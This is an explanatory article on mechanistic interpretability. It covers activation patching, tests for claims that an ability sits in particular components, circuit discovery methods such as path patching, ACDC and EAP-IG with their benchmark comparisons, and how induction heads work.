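# Locating general abilities in language models by activation patching

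## What does it mean to locate an ability in a language model?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter copies an internal value from one run of the network into another run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers use it mostly on language models (the networks behind chatbots) whose weights anyone can download. They have used it and closely related methods to identify small sets of parts that appear to support copying, learning from examples in the prompt, arithmetic and following abstract rules. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

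Researchers in this field often report results such as "these five attention heads do the model's arithmetic". Whether such a claim is true depends on what an attention head is, what they mean by arithmetic, and which experimental results would show the claim to be false.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary,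 then converts the logits into probabilities.

Anyone who wants to take this machine apart benefits from one fact about it: the layers add to the vectors and never overwrite them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the vector that builds up at each position, which is simply the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing of its own. It is the channel through which the layers communicate, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

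$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ add. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. The attention term is a sum with one term per head. So a head in layer 3 can influence an MLP block in layer 20 directly, and an experimenter can change a single term, let the rest of the computation run, and see what difference it makes.

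An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes what it reads there in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. In *The keys to the cabinet*, a head at *cabinet* might put most of its weight on *keys* and carry over the information that the subject is plural, which the model needs to continue with *are* rather than *is*. Elhage and colleagues point out that different weight matrices determine where a head reads from and what it carries over, so the two can be studied separately.

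An MLP block processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector (typically to about four times its length), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the expanded vector are the block's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention heads route and combine information, while MLP blocks transform it and retrieve stored facts.

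Researchers usually count each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks.

### Circuits, coarse and fine

Any component can feed any component in a later layer, so the model forms a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a small part of that graph that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, completes with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They attribute a three-step algorithm to the circuit, with different heads carrying out different steps: find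 the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Researchers can choose how large to make the graph's nodes. A node can be a whole layer, an attention head or MLP block, or a single neuron inside an MLP block. It can also be a learned feature, which is a pattern of activation that a second network is trained to extract from the model, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

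A circuit seems to vary much more from prompt to prompt when its nodes are neurons than when they are larger components, so the finer version is not just a more detailed picture of the same circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five open models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, once with components as nodes (between 234 and 1,188 per model) and once with neurons (between 229,376 and 350,208). For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node, kept the top 10 per cent, and measured what share of that prompt's circuit consisted of nodes that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The median was 88.6 per cent for components and 3.9 per cent for neurons. A preliminary run with learned features, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, gave a result close to that for neurons. "The addition circuit" could therefore mean a stable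 list of components or a list of neurons that changes almost completely from one sum to the next, and anyone making a claim about it needs to specify which.

### Tasks and abilities

A patching experiment requires many prompts of the same form, each with a definite right answer. A task is a dataset of such prompts, usually built from one or a few templates. An ability, in the ordinary sense of "this model can add", covers performance across many tasks and formats, including ones that nobody has written down. In the line of work that Barez and colleagues call capability circuit discovery, researchers define a capability by the dataset that exercises it, and count a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This is a sensible way to start, but the experiment alone can't show anything about the ability beyond the dataset.

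Testing has the same problem. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The concept comes from attempts to test for things, like personality, that no one can verify directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language model benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the same as capabilities. A study that locates a circuit has this problem and a second one, because a model may use different parts to get two versions of a task right.

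Language models can be much better at arithmetic in one format than in another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same sums in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), with one worked example in each prompt. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent in digits, 36.4 per cent in English words, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian. A person who can add in digits can also add in words, if they know the language. For these models, we would need further evidence before treating a circuit found on digits as a circuit for more than sums in digits. When the team compared each model's most important neurons for digits with those for English words, on average about 15 per cent of the neurons on either list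 were on both. Some caution is needed with this figure because neuron-level circuits vary considerably even within a single task. Still, the overlap was even lower for Spanish and Italian, the formats in which the models did worse.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, go further and doubt whether "the circuit for a task" exists. In GPT-2 small, they found that prompt templates for subject-verb agreement (the *keys … are* problem) fell into two groups, with heavy overlap between circuits within each group and almost none between the groups. They also found template-dependent circuits on two other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. They argue that a task is a human notion, roughly a set of prompts that a person could handle with one algorithm, and that a model may not group prompts the same way. Because the number of possible templates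 is unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. They suggest instead defining a task as a set of prompts that engage the same circuit.

Results from models of this size are weak support for that conclusion, and there is evidence against it from the same piece of grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that alone recovers 83 per cent of the behaviour on its original template, and 81 to 88 per cent on every altered version except the one with an adverb just before the verb. The circuit also works with subjects and verbs that weren't used to find it. So a circuit found on one template can generalise, but testing it only on that template can't show whether it does.

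### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning presents a problem even before anyone tries to locate it, because the term has two definitions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares them.

One such ability is few-shot learning. The prompt shows some worked examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", and the model is right if it continues with "late". Few-shot accuracy is the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly.

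The other has no examples and no task. A model's loss on a token is higher the less probability the model gave that token, and it tends to fall over the course of a long text. Suppose an article introduces a Dr Okonkwo in its opening line. The surname is hard to predict the first time, but easy several paragraphs later, after another "Dr". Olsson and colleagues compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, and called the difference the in-context learning score. If the loss drops from 3.0 to 2.6, the extra context has lowered it by 0.4. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, renamed the score token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy.

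Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it is general and doesn't depend on which tasks an experimenter picks, though they conceded that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. They also believed that it correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks. But Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures depend on different heads, so a head that matters greatly for one can be nearly irrelevant to the other. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts any case where context lowers the loss on later tokens as in-context learning, which makes few-shot learning a rather narrow special case. Researchers can locate an ability without settling which measure captures the real in-context learning, as long as they name the measure they used.

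### Five tests for a claim about location

Suppose somebody claims that a set of components, S, is where a model does its maths. Five tests bear on the claim.

**Necessity** asks whether the ability goes when S goes. **Sufficiency** asks whether S can do the job with the rest of the model neutralised, meaning that the experimenter fixes every other component at some reference value. Barez and colleagues give formulas for both, which come to this, with M as a score such as accuracy:

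$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model without } S)}{M(\text{full model})} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Faithfulness, a measure closely related to sufficiency, uses a pair of matched prompts with different right answers. It is the shift in the circuit's output between the two prompts as a fraction of the full model's shift, so a value of 1 means the two shifts match perfectly.

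The two tests can give different results. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found sets of five heads whose removal badly damages a model's ability to do maths. When they kept heads of this kind and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly.

**Consistency** is whether the model uses the same components for each example of a task. If it doesn't, a circuit averaged over a thousand prompts may not be the circuit the model uses for any one of them. The recurrence figures of 88.6 and 3.9 per cent measure consistency.

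**Specificity** is whether S matters more to this task than to others. Li and Subramani measure it by taking the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit and subtracting the average accuracy it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. If the difference is near zero, as it often is for component-level circuits, the circuit is not specific to its task.

**Transfer** is whether the claim holds for new prompts and new models. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the indirect-object circuit on two variants of the prompt that it should have been unable to solve if the published algorithm were right. The circuit solved them anyway, and did better than the full model. So a circuit can carry over to new prompts even when the explanation of how it works does not. Often the circuit itself fails to carry over. *Data-driven Circuit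 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests 136 pairs of task variants in three models, and in fewer than half of the pairs was a circuit found on one variant faithful to the other.

The test is harder even to state across models, because head 5 of layer 9 in one model does not correspond to head 5 of layer 9 in another. One first has to decide what would make two circuits the same, a question that *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) takes up. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that, for models of around a billion parameters from different families, asking for "the circuit for capability X" is a malformed question. It compares the models to vertebrates, octopuses and insects, which all see but use different proteins to do so.

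One attention head in Llama 3.1 8B shows why a single test isn't enough to locate an ability. The head is in the second layer and is labelled L1H29 (counting from zero). When Bair and colleagues set its output to zero, accuracy fell by 81.3 percentage points on maths, averaged over two datasets, by 63.4 points on coding, and by 37.9 on a set of general benchmarks. With the head zeroed, the model often repeated a single sentence of its working on maths problems, and on one coding test it returned the same function for checking prime numbers whatever the question was. Bair and colleagues call such components universal heads, which is a slight overstatement because the model's scores on swearing and rhyming didn't fall. Other models have shared components too. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 that belonged to the circuits of all six of their tasks, including half of the model's MLP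 blocks and a head whose attention goes mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

If someone claimed that L1H29 is where Llama does its maths, only the specificity test would separate it from the real maths heads. L1H29 passes the necessity test by a huge margin, and it almost certainly passes for consistency, because a loss that large has to involve most of the problems. It does well on transfer, since removing it damages performance on both maths datasets, and similar heads appear in the early layers of all three Llama models in the study and two of the three Qwen models. As one head out of 1,024, it is very unlikely to pass for sufficiency, but the real maths heads fail that test too. Removing the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues identified in the same model lowered the score by 40.6 points on a set of school maths problems and by 1.0 point on the general benchmarks. Removing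 L1H29 alone does more damage to maths than removing all five, so a ranking based only on that damage would place it above them.

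## How does activation patching work?

Setting the output of L1H29 to zero removes everything the head contributes, including anything unrelated to maths. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the head's output with its output from a run on a slightly different prompt, which changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

A model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing a component hurts the prediction if the component handles any of these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching lets the experimenter pick one. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version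 of the sentence shows which ones keep track of the language.

### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt that elicits the behaviour, and the experimenter saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, it gets a matching prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour.
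3. In the patched run, it gets the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

With M as some score for the right answer, the normalised effect of the patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

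An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component and averages each component's effect over many pairs of prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, that takes 1,056 patched runs per pair, and many more if each token position gets its own patch.

Here is an invented example. On the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, clean →", a model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.80. The corrupted prompt has the same words with the answers shuffled ("hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, clean →"), so the examples no longer show antonyms, and the probability of "dirty" is 0.10. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 0.38:

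$$\frac{0.38 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.40$$

Copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. The experimenter can also copy the head's corrupted output into the clean run, which is called noising. In this example, noising lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.73, a drop of 0.07, or 10% of the 0.70 difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

### Why denoising and noising disagree

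So the same head accounts for 40 per cent of the behaviour by one measurement and 10 per cent by the other. Both figures are right, because denoising measures how much of the behaviour the head's clean output can restore when everything else is corrupted, while noising measures how much the model loses when only that head is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda explain how the two can differ by imagining two heads, A and B, that feed a later component.

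In an OR arrangement, the later component needs a signal from either head. Denoising A works well, because one good signal is enough. Noising A does very little, because B still supplies the signal. The antonym head looks like this, and a natural follow-up would be to noise it together with other candidates and see whether the probability drops by much more than the sum of their separate losses. (Some heads take over only after another one fails, which makes redundancy harder still to spot.)

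In an AND arrangement, the later component needs both signals, and the results are reversed. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour while B is still corrupted, but noising either head breaks it. An experimenter who only uses denoising could therefore miss both heads.

The two effects in the example still differ when converted to log odds, where they are 0.48 and 0.11. The gap therefore doesn't come from using probabilities, which compress differences near 0 and 1.

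Denoising also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising picks out the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the information passes through the patched component, but the rest of the circuit may be earlier in the model.

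### A circuit built by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used experiments of this kind to trace the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

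Ordinary patching can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. The model runs on the original sentence, but one target, such as the logits or a group of later heads, receives the head's output from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. No other attention head passes the change on to the target. If the logit difference drops, the direct route from the head to the target matters.

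Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), have a large direct effect in favour of the right name. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to, so they were called name movers. Two others, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes the model worse at the task.

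Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching on the name movers' queries, which determine where a head attends, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that they called S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John", mainly by passing on the position of the first "John" and to a lesser extent the name itself.

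The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" is repeated. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" and rely on still earlier heads to record, at that token, which token came before it.

The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class consists of backups that take over when the experimenters disable the name movers. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average, and the remaining heads kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They left the MLP blocks running, so the test replaced only the outputs of attention heads.

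If the model answers with the name that doesn't repeat, as the circuit suggests, an extra mention of "Mary" should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead.

But the circuit failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues set for it. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both about equally. They searched for sets of heads that broke this rule and found some whose removal left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A much smaller circuit, without the backups and the negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so high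 faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

Circuit diagrams also rely on the assumption that measurements from single heads still hold after other heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much this assumption can hide. Suppose that one number summarises each of five heads, and that the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in these numbers, including products such as A × B. The polynomial has 56 coefficients. If the connections between the heads are linear, patching one head at a time can determine only 16 independent combinations of these coefficients, however many values the experimenter tries. The other 40 combinations, or 71.4 per cent, do not affect any of the measurements.

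Kadu and colleagues tested for such a hidden interaction in a real circuit, between an S-inhibition head and a name mover. They measured the name mover's effect twice, once with the earlier head as normal and once with its output changed. The effect shifted by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The single-head figure therefore seems safe to reuse for this link, though they treat the result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was unresolved.

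### Choices that change the result

Researchers can check other patching experiments against the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda used it to show that the details of a patching experiment matter a lot.

The results of activation patching can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and concluded that a model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, once with noise and once by swapping in a similar word ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum"). The noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because they suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training.

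The results also depend on which words the experimenter swaps. Zhang and Nanda first replaced the second "John" in the IOI sentence with "Mary" and patched one head at a time. Scoring by logit difference, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every technique they tried found all three name movers. The swaps trace different information, since changing the second "John" alters which of the two names is the answer, while changing the names themselves shows where the model handles their values. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring, since these isolate the information each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

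Probability is an easy score to read, but it can mislead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide heads that reduce the model's performance. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, probability did not reveal negative name mover 11.10, but logit difference did.

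Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any head that raises both names' logits equally. However, a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply breaks the model can weaken this preference and look like an improvement. KL divergence, a third option, measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean one. It detects the effects of both helpful and harmful components, as well as changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, and they trust logit difference the most when the scores disagree. They would keep accuracy for confirming a circuit, because many components contribute to an answer without changing it from wrong to right on their own.

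An experimenter can patch a component at every token position or at just one. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes patching the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and position at a time, on a pair of IOI prompts that differ only in the second mention of a name. In the early layers, only patches at that name have an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the effect jumps to the last token of the prompt. Patching only at the last token would miss the heads that act before this jump.

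The conclusion about position can also depend on the score. When Zhang and Nanda swapped words in factual prompts, the total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens if they measured probability, but 1.22 times if they measured logit difference. Patching several neighbouring layers at once can also exaggerate a peak. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the settings Meng and colleagues originally used, it gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one by one.

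Removing a component means choosing something to replace its output. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over many prompts. This average keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so they used sentences with three different names, because an average over real IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. Resample ablation uses the component's value from another prompt, and is the same as noising.

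No ablation method is best in every case. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for circuit analysis, cites evidence that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

### Letting an algorithm do the tracing

Tracing a circuit by hand takes considerable work and judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of components and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what flows along the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then deletes the edge for good if

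$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between their outputs. ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases this divergence by less than a threshold τ, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Because deletions are permanent, ACDC tests each edge in a graph that has already lost many others, which gives it some protection against redundancy.

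Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well with the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, finding them only at very low thresholds. The results also depended on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

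ACDC is slow because each candidate edge requires its own run of the model. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. It treats the model as if it were linear near the corrupted prompt. For an activation a, the estimated change in the score is

$$M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

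The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass, the operation developers use to train a network, computes it for every activation in the model. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces the computation about 30,000-fold.

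The estimate is decent for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as replacing the entire residual stream. Nanda recommends using it to make a shortlist, then checking that with actual activation patching.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP), described in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), applies the idea to edges. It scores every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. It can't use KL divergence as the score. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

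A similar problem can affect any score that levels off. Suppose a head's output moves gradually from its corrupted value to its clean one, and the score rises steadily by 0.30 over the first half of the move, then stays flat. The true effect is 0.30, but the gradient at the corrupted end gives an estimate of 0.60, and the gradient at the clean end gives 0. Averaging the gradients at five evenly spaced points, the last at the clean end, gives 0.24, which is much closer.

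This averaging is the idea behind EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, with m steps, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to v, and $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings. The model runs on m blends of the two sets of embeddings, the last of which is the clean set, and the formula averages the gradients. Seth and colleagues write out a variant that blends the activations at v instead of the embeddings. With m = 1, EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

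*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that on three tasks, any number of steps above two gave similarly faithful circuits. It uses five steps, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. It also reports that the scores don't accurately approximate real patching effects, even though the circuits are faithful. A high EAP-IG score is therefore a good reason to include an edge in a candidate circuit, but it shouldn't be reported as the edge's indirect effect.

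### Which method finds the best circuits?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They used four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, they built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges up to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size. One of their two measures is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and a line at 1, which penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better. These are some of the results on the second measure:

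| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

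EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average on both measures. Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG are meant to approximate, did best on IOI in GPT-2 small and badly in Qwen. It was too slow to run on the larger models, and Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so much compute. They also note that measuring each edge separately may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

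Circuits of whole components did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's outgoing edges when a circuit includes that head, so these circuits can't be as sparse as circuits of edges. If researchers report an ability as a list of heads, a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that they picked the wrong heads.

Later methods have improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a shared task built on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods and got the best results on the first measure. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed the EAP-IG scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose sign kept changing, and did especially well on the second measure. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues concluded that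 there was "no clear winner", because the best method depended on the measure. In 2026, Seth and colleagues still recommended EAP-IG as the default.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the ranking. It compares circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG and by ACDC, which isn't among the methods in Mueller and colleagues' results. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15 per cent.

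Part of the explanation may be that the benchmark gives very little weight to small circuits. Its measures are areas over the whole range of circuit sizes, and circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges cover only a tenth of that range. A method whose circuits were useless below 3 per cent of the edges and perfect above that would score about 0.03, as good as most of the best results in the table. In GPT-2 small, 3 per cent is nearly 1,000 edges, while ACDC's circuit for comparing years has 68.

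## Which components carry out induction?

The induction heads in the IOI circuit are useful for much more than sentences about Mary and John. Whenever token A is followed by token B in a text and A comes up again, an induction head raises the score of B, as when "Dr" comes up again in the article about Dr Okonkwo. In small models, researchers can explain this behaviour down to the weight matrices.

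### Two heads in sequence

To predict "Okonkwo" at the second "Dr", a head has to attend to the earlier "Okonkwo". The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector at each position it could attend to. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more attention the key's position gets.

The query at the second "Dr" can carry the information that the current token is "Dr". But the stream at "Okonkwo" initially contains no information about "Dr", so its key has nothing for the query to match. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies this information. At every position, it attends to the token just before and adds a record of that token to the stream. The stream at "Okonkwo" then also records that "Dr" came before it.

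Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the vectors of the two tokens, and $P$ for the matrix that the previous-token head applies to whatever it reads. Ignoring layer normalisation and all other components, the stream at B is $e_B + Pe_A$, and the induction head's attention score from the second A to B is

$$(W_Q e_A)\cdot W_K(e_B + P e_A) = (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K P e_A)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce its queries and keys. The term with $e_B$ compares "Dr" with "Okonkwo", and there is no reason for it to be large. The term with $P$ compares "Dr" with "Dr". It is large if training has shaped the matrices so that every token matches itself. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, with K for key, because the earlier head influences the later one through its keys.

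Once the induction head attends to "Okonkwo", its other matrices copy that token's identity to the current position, which raises the token's logit. This mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, so the circuit also works on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

A standard one-layer model can't carry out induction, because its keys depend only on the token at each position. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key mixed the token's own key with the previous token's key, in learned proportions. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

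Induction heads can work in at least one other way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there, so the earlier head affects its queries rather than its keys. But GPT-2 small seems to have the standard circuit too. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang of the IOI circuit paper) used the weights to calculate how well each head's output lines up with what every later head reads. Previous-token head 4.11 was the best match for the keys of all five induction heads. Weights show which connections are possible but not how much the model uses them, so GPT-2 small may use both mechanisms.

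### The induction score

Researchers usually find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Grammar and meaning are no help with random tokens, so the model can only predict the second copy by using the first. A head's induction score is the average attention it places, from each token in the second copy, on the token that came after the same token in the first copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for a sequence of N tokens:

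$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{p,q}$ is the attention from position p to position q. For the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the sum starts with $a_{6,2}$, the attention from the second A to the first B.

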